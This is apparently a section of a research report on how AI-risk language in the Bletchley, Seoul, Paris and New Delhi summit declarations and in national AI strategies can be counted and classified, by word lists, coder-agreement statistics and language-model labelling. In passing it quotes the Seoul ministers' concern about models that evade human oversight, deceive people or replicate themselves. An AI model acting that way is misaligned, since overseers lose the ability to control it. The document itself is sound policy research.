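All of this assumes that words occur independently, which is plainly untrue of diplomatic texts. Writers repeat themselves, and one sentence in the Bletchley Declaration contains "safety" three times. Negotiators also choose words one by one, and sometimes fight over them. Before the Paris summit, the news service MLex saw an early draft in which governments "committed to a clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary promises made at earlier summits. In the final statement they merely "note" those promises. According to MLex, the final statement also dropped the work of the network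 of AI safety institutes. Neither edit was random, and a count of safety words would register only the second.

Copied text can also lead to double counting. The draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February 2026 is almost word for word the declaration that governments adopted in New Delhi, and it already lacks "safe", "safety" and "risk". Treating the draft and the final text as independent results would count one decision twice.

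The calculation is still useful for identifying absences that are too weak to mention without other evidence, such as that of "catastrophic" at New Delhi. It can't show whether an omission was deliberate, because the count would be zero whether governments argued over the word for hours and struck it out or nobody proposed it.

Where drafts exist, they are better evidence of intent. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, includes the full Paris draft of 30 January 2025, which already contained very little about AI risks. Much of the narrowing therefore happened before the final days of negotiation. A researcher can compare that draft with the adopted statement to see which sentences changed, without needing a statistical model of chance variation.

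### Checking the judgements

Several of the rules above require a reader to decide what a passage is about, and readers can disagree. One of the hardest cases is the word "benchmarks" in the New Delhi passage on the Trusted AI Commons. A benchmark can measure whether a model helps people make weapons or how well it translates Hindi. The declaration doesn't specify which kind, so under the rules the word doesn't count as a match for safety testing. Another reader could reasonably treat the heading, "Secure and Trusted AI", as enough context to count it. This decision determines whether New Delhi has one match for safety testing or none.

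The usual check is for two people to label the same passages separately and compare the results. The share on which they agree is a poor measure, because people who mostly answer "no" will agree often by luck. Coder agreement therefore needs a correction for chance. The most common one in content analysis is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

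α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the coders, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. In his smallest example, two coders, Meg and Owen, each judge ten items. Here, a label of 1 can stand for "contains frontier-risk language".

| Number of items | Owen gives a 1 | Owen gives a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg gives a 1 | 1 | 1 |
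| Meg gives a 0 | 3 | 5 |

Meg and Owen agree on six items out of ten, but much of that agreement could be chance because 14 of their 20 labels are zeros. If someone shuffled all 20 labels and dealt them out in pairs, the two labels would differ in about 44 per cent of pairs, compared with 40 per cent for Meg and Owen. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.442, or 0.095, barely better than shuffling. They both found frontier-risk language in only one item and disagreed on four others.

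Frontier-risk passages are rare in most policy documents, which makes alpha strict. If two readers label 40 paragraphs and each marks three as frontier-risk, with two in common, they agree on 95 per cent of the paragraphs, but alpha is only 0.64. Many researchers require at least 0.80 and accept 0.67 to 0.80 only for tentative conclusions, so this result would fail. Some statisticians consider this strictness a defect and prefer measures that are less sensitive to rare labels. It seems right for this task, because the dispute is about whether those few paragraphs exist.

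Alpha can't be calculated if both readers mark every New Delhi paragraph 0, because the expected disagreement is then zero and the formula divides by it. The readers should therefore label passages from all four summits together, preferably in mixed order and with the summits' names removed, so that they don't expect to find less in the later ones.

Coders can also use a scale, such as 0 for no mention, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a detailed passage. Alpha must then count a disagreement between 0 and 2 as larger than one between 0 and 1. In a second example, with four coders and 12 items, Krippendorff gets 0.743 if the labels are treated as categories and 0.815 if they are treated as ranks. A published alpha means little unless the researcher says which version it is. Alpha can also be calculated with missing data, an advantage that Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) stress in their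 guide. This helps with national strategies in several languages, since few coders could read them all.

When coders disagree, they should work out why, rewrite the rule and label a fresh set of passages. If they instead settle the disputed items by discussion and report the improved agreement, the score won't show how consistently they apply the rule on their own. High agreement also doesn't make the labels correct. Two coders told to count every "safety" would agree perfectly, but both would wrongly count mentions of social safety nets as frontier-risk language.

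The main change since 2013 is that a language model can serve as one of the readers and recognise wording that no list anticipated, which makes validation more important. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) combined expert judgement with computer analysis of texts to write scoring guides for AI policies, then compared commercial models with a model calibrated to those guides. They warn that commercial models' answers vary with the prompt and the model, and argue that every scoring system contains value choices that its makers should disclose. They score "safety and security" as a single attribute, apart from national security. This choice would matter a great deal for the summit texts, because a government could replace "safety" with "security" throughout a document and keep much the same score.

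## Using language models to classify whole collections of strategies

National strategies take much longer to read than the four summit texts, which a person can finish in an afternoon. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) found 95 published strategies by the end of 2025 and another 30 in preparation, in more languages than most research teams can read. A language model can label thousands of passages cheaply, but it makes mistakes that a word count does not.

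### From passage to score

Researchers first need a taxonomy, a fixed list of categories with definitions. Several recent studies use the MIT AI Risk Domain Taxonomy, which divides the risks of AI into 24 subdomains, from toxic content to "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". A researcher puts the definitions and a text into a prompt, and the model returns a label or a score. Human readers then independently label some of the same texts, and the researcher compares their labels with the model's output.

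*Unmitigated* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, follows this procedure closely. The model first classified each passage by whether it mentioned an AI risk, then assigned one or more of the 24 subdomains to those that did. Human reviewers independently coded a random sample. The model was used mainly to find passages, and a person then reviewed all the labels for each company, with the quoted evidence and the original documents, before deciding whether the company had acknowledged a risk.

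Checking a model against human reviewers is only as reliable as the reviewers' own judgments. In *Unmitigated*, reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.43 to 0.72. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement, and by the usual standard for alpha, most of that range would be too low even for tentative conclusions. The study tested whether the model was no worse than a human coder, and a model can pass that test while disagreeing with people quite often.

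Language models have their clearest advantage over word lists when a document expresses a concept in different words. For example, the phrase "infallible off-switch" in the Bletchley Chair's Summary matches nothing on the word list for loss of control, but a model given a definition of the concept has a good chance of identifying it.

### The MIT and CSET governance map

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has applied this method on the largest scale so far, working with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs the AGORA archive of AI laws, standards and similar documents. In the pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) mapped more than 950 AGORA documents. CSET reports that they chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the task after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The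 April 2026 update, summarised in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), covers more than 1,000 documents and adds categories such as legislative status and AI lifecycle stage.

Six documents are enough to compare models on common subjects, but not on rare ones. About one in 18 of the American federal documents on the map mentions the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. If the researchers had drawn six of those documents at random, there would have been a 71 per cent chance that none mentioned it. The pilot may therefore provide almost no evidence of how well the model recognises loss of control.

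The scoring rules appear in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, by Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who used the map's scores to study 684 federal documents.

| Score | Name | What the document contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No coverage | No mention of the risk |
| 2 | Minimal coverage | A few sentences at most, with no specific measures against the risk |
| 3 | Good coverage | Explicit measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more |

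A document has to address the risk itself to score 2 or 3. For instance, a description of how an agency supervises AI does not count as coverage of "governance failure" unless the document explains how that supervision might fail. The rule is sensible, but none of the 24 subdomains is about safety testing, because testing is a safety measure and not a risk. A law that required developers to test their models without saying what might go wrong could therefore score 1 on every subdomain.

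The top score also combines warning of a risk with proposing a procedure, which must be scored separately to test the retreat claim. A government could warn vividly of human extinction and score only 2 if it proposed no procedure. A fall from 3 to 2 could mean that a government had dropped a procedure but kept the warning.

These are the results of Hung and colleagues for the subdomains closest to frontier risk, with two others for comparison:

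| Risk subdomain | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Good coverage | Good coverage as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
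| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |

The risk of AI pursuing its own goals is the category closest to loss of control, and only ten federal documents in six years treat it in detail. The low number of mentions is more informative than the low share with good coverage (26 per cent), because brief treatment is normal in these documents. No subdomain reaches 50 per cent for good coverage, and privacy, a far more established concern, also gets 26 per cent. Reclassifying a single document would change the figure for AI pursuing its own goals by almost three points.

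The weapons category is harder to interpret because it includes cyberattacks. A bill about ransomware and a bill about AI-designed pathogens could both be among its 112 documents. Anyone who wants a figure for catastrophic risk would have to read those documents and separate the two kinds.

This corpus cannot show whether governments changed their language, for three reasons. It covers only the United States. It includes proposed laws as well as enacted ones, so some of the wording comes from individual members of Congress whose bills never passed. And Hung and colleagues report one total for January 2020 to January 2026, a period that includes all of Biden's administration and parts of both of Trump's. A useful next step would be to split the same scores by year and type of document, which would show whether mentions of dangerous capabilities peaked in 2023, though only for the United States.

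The full map also consists mostly of US federal documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the results do not represent AI governance worldwide. It also found that the model tends to overstate coverage when a document contains governance-related language, and it advises users to read the scores as "broad patterns rather than precise measurements". According to its overview page, *The MIT AI Governance Map*, a systematic validation study is still under way, and the team is using spot-checks for now.

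Over-attribution may have inflated the figure for "governance failure", the second most mentioned risk in the federal documents, with 267. This is the category where a model could most easily mistake ordinary talk of oversight for a discussion of risk. The rule about addressing the risk itself is meant to prevent this, but the warning suggests that it does not always work.

The same bias could distort a comparison over time. An earlier executive order about safe AI contains far more governance language than a later plan to build data centres, so the model would wrongly identify more risks in the order and exaggerate any decline. If the bias were equally strong in every document, it would raise all the scores but leave the trend roughly intact.

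The map's history shows how much results can depend on the scoring method. In the pilot, the three most covered risks were governance failure, system security and lack of transparency, according to CSET. On the current map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative ranks system security first and transparency fifth, behind two risks that were not in the pilot's top three. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, in the Substack newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, reports that between the two versions the team replaced a five-point scale with the three-point one and revised the prompts to reduce overconfident scoring. The corpus also grew, but apparently not by much, so the new scale and prompts probably caused part of the change in ranking. If one set of scores had described 2023 and the other 2026, that change would have looked like a shift in policy.

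### Studies of national strategies

Three recent studies have the opposite strength. They cover dozens of countries, but they look for other things.

Antoine and Chalmers scored the strategies of their 56 countries on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They describe the scoring as "text-based rather than keyword-based", so two strategies can score alike even if they use different vocabulary. They then measured how the strategies balanced ethics and regulation against growth and innovation, and sorted the countries into four groups. The groups don't follow the usual blocs. China is in one with India, Japan and Estonia, and France and Germany are in another with Saudi Arabia and South Korea.

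None of the eight themes is frontier risk. A passage on models that help build weapons would presumably raise a country's score for regulation or ethics, but so would a passage on biased hiring software. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, is in the same growth-oriented group as the United States, Bangladesh and Brazil. This grouping may fairly describe its latest strategy as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the strategy discusses loss of control at all. The study also uses only one strategy per country, so it cannot show change over time.

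Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, a conference abstract from the University of Melbourne, describes a corpus much better suited to the question. It contains all available national strategies published by 86 countries between 2017 and 2026, in their various languages. Zhumadilov uses language models, with human validation, to extract what political scientists call frames. A frame combines a definition of a problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. The categories come from the strategies rather than from a list drawn up in advance.

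In preliminary results, Zhumadilov finds that strategies usually combine several frames, most often with an emphasis on building capacity. Frames about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology are concentrated among lower-income countries and middle powers. The abstract mentions no frame about catastrophic harm. This is weak evidence that the strategies lack one, because a method that looks for recurring patterns can easily group a rare subject under a broader one such as "risk" or "security".

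Zhumadilov's scores measure each frame's share of a strategy's emphasis, so one frame can gain only if another loses. If a government devotes ten paragraphs to dangerous models in a 50-paragraph strategy and repeats all ten in a later strategy of 100, the share falls from 20 to 10 per cent, assuming emphasis follows length, although the government has withdrawn nothing. The later summits had wider agendas, which creates the same problem for rates per 1,000 words. A study of retreat from frontier-risk language would need the number of passages as well as their share.

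Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 of the 95 national strategies and three regional ones, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They recorded each strategy's goals, methods and principles, and asked whether countries were becoming more alike. Nearly all of the 74 strategies support national research (71) and ethical use of AI (68), but countries still differ on human rights, public participation and principles such as diversity and inclusion.

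These headline results do not include catastrophic risk, loss of control or safety testing. "Ethical AI use" is far too broad to stand in for them. Nearly every strategy receives that code, so it also can't be used to detect a retreat. A strategy whose ethics section was cut from ten pages to one sentence would still receive it. However, Faveri and Bhasin write in their account of how strategies have developed that the second-generation plans of major economies give more weight to "safety frameworks", alongside computing power, data and skills. This conflicts with a simple story of retreat, but it is a background remark, not a coded result, and a safety framework could be about medical devices as easily as frontier models.

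### The missing study

No published study seems to have coded national AI strategies for catastrophic risk or loss of control, even at a single date, though several come close.

*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) counts ten keywords, including "risk" and "safe", in official AI documents from 11 countries and the EU. The reported frequency of "risk" ranges from about 0.5 per 1,000 words for China to 8.9 for Australia. The paper also reports that none of the documents addresses artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI with general cognitive capabilities comparable to or beyond human intelligence. But governments can describe a model that escapes human oversight without using that term. The table also compares the EU's AI Act, a statute, with much less binding documents.

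The *Chapter 4 companion material* on the book website Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk codes the AI governance frameworks of all G20 members on six dimensions related to control. It concludes that they all treat AI as a tool under human direction rather than an actor in its own right. This is about the closest anyone has come to coding loss of control across governments. But it covers frameworks in general, relies partly on other organisations' policy trackers and codes every country the same way on the main point, so it would not detect a change in wording.

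Other researchers rate countries' preparedness. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) assesses national capabilities under six headings. It covers 40 countries and includes the prevention of existential risk, according to a summary by ABBL, Luxembourg's banking association. The World Internet Conference rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, with a cutoff of 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent of those countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. These ratings cover institutions and rules, and a country can build a testing laboratory without mentioning catastrophe in its strategy.

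*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, by Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), is the most useful example to follow in this group. It compares the official policies of seven countries and the EU, partly on whether they govern serious AI risks. The researchers must cite the provision that supports each score, so readers can check it. They also record which documents they included, where they searched and what evidence was missing.

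| Study | Texts or countries | What the researchers measure | Why it does not settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung and colleagues | 684 US federal documents | Mentions and detail for 24 risks | One country, six years pooled |
| Antoine and Chalmers | Latest strategies of 56 countries | Eight policy themes | No frontier-risk theme, one date |
| Zhumadilov | Strategies of 86 countries, 2017 to 2026 | Share of emphasis on each frame | No catastrophic-risk frame in the preliminary results |
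| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 national and three regional strategies | Goals, approaches and principles | No frontier-risk code in the main results |
| Koundouri and colleagues | Documents of 11 countries and the EU | Ten keywords | One date, mixed document types |
| World Internet Conference | 24 countries | Readiness for frontier AI risks | Rates arrangements, not wording |

Regional studies do not fill the gap either, though *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) finds that African strategies engage with AI safety unevenly and focus mainly on near-term risks.

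### How models get it wrong

The most detailed error figures come from company reports. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) tested a model's labels on 474 passages that a human had annotated. For the broad label "risk", the model found 97 per cent of the 101 true cases, and 82 per cent of the passages it flagged were correct. It also flagged 40 passages as "harm", all of them wrongly, because the sample contained no true cases of harm.

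Agreement was also lower for finer categories. The researchers measured it by dividing the number of labels that the human and the model shared by the number that either had used. If a person marks a passage as "weapons" and "loss of control" and the model marks it as "weapons" and "security", they share one label out of three, a score of 0.33. The average score was also 0.33 for the study's ten types of risk, compared with 0.73 for the broad types of mention. These figures may overstate how well the model did, because a single annotator wrote the original labels and the team then reconsidered each one that differed from the model's.

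Misclassification affects rare categories most because so many paragraphs could be wrongly flagged. In a hypothetical example, two strategies have 400 paragraphs each. The earlier one has ten paragraphs on loss of control and the later one has none. The model finds nine of the ten, but it also wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other paragraphs in both strategies.

| | True passages | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags |
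|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier strategy | 10 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Later strategy | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The government has completely dropped the subject of loss of control, but the model's count falls by only 43 per cent, from 21 paragraphs to 12, so the later strategy would still seem to discuss it. The error is easy to correct in this case, because a person who read the 33 flagged paragraphs would correct the totals to nine and zero.

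Grading documents is harder for models than spotting topics in them. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) used a model to compare AI safety documents category by category. Its scores differed from those of human annotators by an average of one to two points on a five-point scale, although the humans largely agreed with each other. A typical revision of a strategy might move a score by one point, so errors of that size could hide a real change or create the appearance of one. The study recommends the system as an aid for drafting summaries and suggesting differences for people to check.

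### Models or word lists

Anyone who repeats a word count with the same file and rules will get the same number, even ten years later. A model's answer depends on its version and the prompt, as Carvão and colleagues warned about commercial models, and sometimes changes between two runs of the same prompt. Companies also update and withdraw their models. If a team scored the 2023 strategies with one version and the 2026 strategies with its successor, it could not tell whether a change in the scores came from the governments or the software.

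The strongest argument for using language models is that they can apply one definition to French, Chinese and English originals, so researchers don't depend on how a translator rendered *sécurité* or *anquan*. Both words can mean "safety" or "security", so the model still has to choose between them, and researchers won't see that choice unless the prompt asks for the original phrase. A model that is accurate in English may be less accurate in Chinese, so people need to check its results in each language.

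For document pairs, the best design uses both methods. The researcher mixes and anonymises the earlier and later strategies, as for human coders, and scores them in one batch with one model version. The model may still recognise a famous text. The prompt defines catastrophic risk, loss of control and safety testing separately and requires an exact quotation with every label, so that a text search can confirm the quotation exists. The researcher runs the batch several times, publishes the prompt and the answers, and preferably repeats the exercise with a downloadable model that other people can keep.

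A person then reads every flagged passage. The unflagged passages matter just as much, because the claim being tested is that a topic is absent. If a reader checks 300 of them at random and finds none that the model should have flagged, the model could still have missed relevant passages in as many as 1 per cent of cases, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain none about one time in 20. In two strategies with almost 800 unflagged paragraphs between them, that could mean seven or eight passages on frontier risk. A random check is good enough for most documents, but someone should read the whole strategy before reporting that a government has stopped mentioning loss of control.

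## What the counts show in the four summit texts

"Safety" was about as frequent in the main Seoul text as in the Bletchley text, about half as frequent in Paris's, and absent from New Delhi's. The frequency of "risk" fell more sharply. The table gives the number of matches in each text, with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Statement of Intent | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris statement | New Delhi Declaration |
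|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,135 | 682 | 431 | 1,771 | 793 | 891 |
| Safe, safety | 15 (13.2) | 12 (17.6) | 15 (34.8) | 25 (14.1) | 6 (7.6) | 0 |
| Risk, risks | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (2.3) | 22 (12.4) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| Frontier | 8 (7.0) | 2 (2.9) | 0 | 13 (7.3) | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 (4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Loss-of-control wording | 3 (2.6) | 0 | 0 | 5 (2.8) | 0 | 0 |
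| Testing, evaluation | 4 (3.5) | 0 | 4 (9.3) | 4 (2.3) | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 1 (2.3) | 6 (3.4) | 0 | 2 (2.2) |
| Secure | 0 | 2 (2.9) | 1 (2.3) | 5 (2.8) | 2 (2.5) | 1 (1.1) |
| Voluntary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 10 (11.2) |

The counts use the Bletchley text from the UK government, the Seoul texts from the Australian government, the Paris text from Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) and the New Delhi text from the Embassy of India, Belgrade. They exclude headings, footnotes and the signatory lists at the end, but include the names of summits and institutes. The loss-of-control matches at Bletchley are "issues of control", which appears twice, and "alignment with human intent". The five matches in the Seoul Ministerial Statement are "evade human oversight", "deception", "autonomous replication", "misalignment" and a call for developers to preserve "meaningful human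 oversight" of advanced models.

This table lists the three Seoul texts separately, unlike the one in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, and they differ greatly. The Statement of Intent has by far the highest rate for "safety", but leaders used "risk" in it only once and named no danger. They were setting up cooperation between research institutes, so "safety" mostly appears as the name of a scientific field. A text can therefore have a high count for "safety" but no frontier-risk language beyond a few references to testing.

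Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. Their count appears in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. Their column is headed "AI Safety", but that phrase occurs only four times in the Bletchley text and twice in the Paris text, so they must have counted "safe" and "safety". Their Seoul figure is two higher than the hand count. Including the declaration's title and its one use of "safeguards" would explain the difference, but counting titles would also raise Bletchley to 16, one more than they reported.

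The choice of Seoul text matters more than those two words. Singh and colleagues used the leaders' declaration, which makes the series appear to decline slowly at first and then faster. With the Ministerial Statement, the count rises from 15 to 25 before it falls, and the rate hardly changes between the first two summits.

### Bletchley and Seoul: fewer alarming words, more detail

At Bletchley, governments described the dangers of frontier AI in one paragraph out of ten. They wrote that misuse or problems of control could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional, but did not describe what a catastrophe would look like. One reason they gave for concern was that people do not fully understand what these models can do and so find it hard to predict. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and disinformation as a risk that frontier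 models might amplify.

The count for "catastrophic" falls to zero in the ministers' text from Seoul, even though governments were most explicit about catastrophic risks there. One paragraph describes a model that helps non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, "as well as their means of delivery". The next describes a model that evades human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission.

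The ministers did not expand every part of the Bletchley list, however:

| Danger | Bletchley | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" | None | None |
| Weapons | Biotechnology as an area of concern | Help with chemical or biological weapons | None | None |
| Loss of control | "issues of control" | Evading oversight, deception, self-replication | None | None |
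| Cyberattacks | Cybersecurity as an area of concern | Only attacks on AI models themselves | None | Only "security in AI systems" |
| False information | Disinformation and deceptive content | None | "information integrity" | None |

The Ministerial Statement does not mention cyberattacks on other targets or disinformation. Ministers arguably narrowed the subject to weapons and control and treated those two in more depth, rather than simply saying more about danger.

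Governments also qualified their warnings. At Bletchley, they stated that "there is potential for" catastrophic harm. At Seoul, ministers wrote that severe risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability, and that risks above certain thresholds would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". A sceptic could fairly call this a retreat, because a risk that is severe only if nobody takes precautions sounds more manageable. The wording is also closer to how engineers write about hazards, and governments can test a model against thresholds, which ministers planned to identify before the Paris summit.

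The condition "without appropriate mitigations" complicates any claim about how strong the language is, though not about its subject matter. A word list can show that ministers discussed biological weapons, but a reader has to judge whether "severe without appropriate mitigations" is weaker than "catastrophic", and two careful readers could well disagree.

The rate of the word "risk" fell from 15.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 words between Bletchley and Seoul because the Seoul agenda was longer. The "Safety" chapter takes up 686 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement's 1,771 words, and its rate is 20.4, higher than at Bletchley. The chapters on innovation and inclusivity contain 612 words and use "risk" once, in a sentence about disasters and accidents.

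Not all of these risks are frontier risks. The Bletchley Declaration also covers risks in housing, employment and other parts of daily life. Read sentence by sentence, about 12 of its 18 uses concern frontier AI, as do about 15 of the 22 in the Ministerial Statement, or roughly two thirds in each. A few of these classifications are judgement calls, such as whether to count "risk-based policies" because it comes under an agenda for frontier risk.

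*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how leading figures in AI talk about the technology, places the first sign of the turn at Seoul, where governments added innovation to the agenda. The counts partly support this. Words beginning with "innovat" rose from 1.8 per 1,000 at Bletchley to 4.0 in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, then stayed near that level, at 3.8 in Paris and 4.5 in New Delhi. If innovation had pushed out safety, the safety words should have fallen when the innovation words rose, but they held steady at Seoul and fell only nine months later, without a further rise in the innovation words.

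### Paris: safety in lists and in the past

The six uses of "safe" or "safety" in the Paris text show much less of the same concern than a count of general words would suggest. "Safe" appears twice in lists of adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure". "Safety" appears once in a list of topics for global reflection, next to sustainable development, gender equality and consumer protection, and once in the phrase "Trust and Safety". The other two uses are in a sentence commending the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety.

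None of the six appears with a danger or a new measure. The statement uses "risks" only once, in a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". This roughly means the spread of false or manipulated content, the only danger from the Bletchley text that participants named again in Paris. It also fits the phrase "Trust and Safety", which internet companies use for the departments that deal with abusive and misleading content.

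The statement does not mention weapons, and its restriction to civil uses of AI does not explain the omission. Participants noted that earlier summits had the same restriction, yet ministers at Seoul had still discussed weapons in the hands of non-state actors.

Participants in Paris wanted to avoid market concentration, reduce inequalities, and learn more about AI's energy use and its effects on jobs. AI could cause or worsen these problems, so a broad count of harms would include them. They do not count as frontier-risk language because none of them involves catastrophic harm, loss of control or the testing of dangerous models.

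The closest the Paris text comes to mentioning safety testing is the word "audit", which appears between "transparency" and "compute" in a list of projects that a new platform for public-interest AI will support. The word could refer to a test for dangerous capabilities, but nothing in the passage suggests that it does. Counting it would give Paris one match. At Bletchley's rate for the three specific concepts, a text of this length would have between five and six.

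The Paris statement also drops the reference to a scientific report on AI risk. In their Seoul statement, ministers had noted the report's interim version, looked forward to the final one and resolved to advance "future evidence-based reports on AI risk". In Paris, participants reaffirmed their commitment to a related project, a scientific panel on AI under the United Nations, but that sentence contains neither "risk" nor "safety".

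### New Delhi: no named danger

The Paris statement already contained almost none of the terms on the specific lists, and none for frontier AI, severe harm, loss of control or testing. The general terms it did contain, six uses of "safe" or "safety" and one of "risks", do not appear in the New Delhi text.

The New Delhi declaration describes AI mainly as something people lack. It calls for wider access to computing, skills, research infrastructure and applications that already work elsewhere. The closest it comes to naming a harm is recognising AI's growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. The 102-word passage on secure and trusted AI uses the word "security" twice but does not identify what people or systems need protection from.

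The "Safety" chapter at Seoul has ten matches for weapons, loss of control and testing in 686 words. At the same density, this 102-word passage would contain about 1.5 matches on average, and by chance alone it would contain none roughly one time in five. The absence of specific dangers is therefore not good evidence that negotiators struck them out. The decision to give the subject 102 words is more informative, because the subject took up 39 per cent of the ministers' text in Seoul and 11 per cent of the text in New Delhi.

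News coverage can add risks that a declaration leaves out. The AFP news agency's report, carried in Khaleej Times as *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), says the declaration "struck a cautious tone on AI safety risks" and gives misinformation, surveillance and devastating new pathogens as examples. The declaration mentions none of them. AFP may have meant only that governments were guarded about a subject that reporters know well, but a reader could easily conclude that they had warned about pathogens. The report also says governments called the advent of "generative AI" an inflection point, but the declaration refers only to "AI". Researchers who classify summit texts should therefore never use press summaries, or a language model that might have been exposed to them, as a substitute for the document.

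The New Delhi joint text also leaves out the scientific report. In a foreword to the report's 2026 edition, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, looked forward to the summit, where the report would be "showcased". According to Brookings, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the report, presented it there, so governments heard about dangerous capabilities at the summit.

The word "voluntary" did become common, occurring ten times in the New Delhi text. That is 11.2 times per 1,000 words, not far below the rate for "safety" at Bletchley. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, dismissed the summit's outcome to AFP as "another round of generic voluntary promises". The count seems to support Kak, but it can't show that the New Delhi text commits governments to less than the earlier ones, because none of the texts is binding.

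At Bletchley, governments limited their promises with "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times and never used "voluntary". In New Delhi they used "where appropriate" once. Part of the rise in "voluntary" is therefore a change of vocabulary. The change in verbs is better evidence of weaker commitment. Governments "resolve" to do something four times in the Bletchley text, for example to support a research network on frontier safety, but never in the New Delhi text. In New Delhi they "take note" of an initiative six times, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging that something exists without endorsing it.

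Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, disputes the claim that the summit left safety behind. In the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he estimates that more than 60 per cent of the events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. That category is too broad to test the claim, since it would include an event about cheaper computing. The estimate also covers the summit's programme, not its declaration.

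Ravindran argues that existential risk is the wrong place to start a conversation in countries that could use AI to improve basic health care and education, and welcomes the summit's broad focus on impact. This makes it less likely that the missing words were left out by accident, but it does not show who left them out. Ravindran was also describing the summit as a whole, not the negotiation of the text.

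Some of the content went into companion papers. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of results, includes a framework for the Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note on governance. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes the framework as covering evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments and red-teaming methods. The word list would match "red-teaming" and probably "evaluation". By February 2026, UNICEF and twenty-two countries had endorsed the framework, including Britain, France and Japan but not the United States.

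The framework is outside the series because a smaller group backs it, but some governments did agree in New Delhi on a text about testing. It is unclear how much of that testing concerns dangerous models. CPPR gives the example of a government checking the fairness of an AI system it wants to buy. Ravindran stresses tools that show whether frontier models, and systems built on them, are fit for use in developing countries. Both kinds of testing are worthwhile, but neither tests whether a model helps with biological weapons.

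### From "safety" to "security"

"Secure" and "security" do not become more common as "safety" disappears. This counts against the account given by Singh and colleagues, who describe a pivot from safety to "secure and trusted AI" and consider that India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include security.

The next table shows how often "security" appears right next to "safe" or "safety", excluding uses in "food security", "energy security" and the name of the UN Security Council.

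| Text | "Secure" and "security" in connection with AI | Rate per 1,000 words | Next to "safe" or "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 0 | 0 | None |
| Seoul Declaration | 2 | 2.9 | 2 |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 2 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 9 | 5.1 | 9 |
| Paris statement | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 3 | 3.4 | None |

Security first appeared in the summit texts at Seoul, 21 months before New Delhi. The Seoul Ministerial Statement always paired it with safety, as "safe, secure and trustworthy" or "safety and security". The Paris text kept "safe, secure and trustworthy", but the New Delhi text dropped "safe" and left "secure" on its own. Safety words disappeared entirely in New Delhi. Security words remained, at a lower rate than in the Ministerial Statement and within one match of the Paris count.

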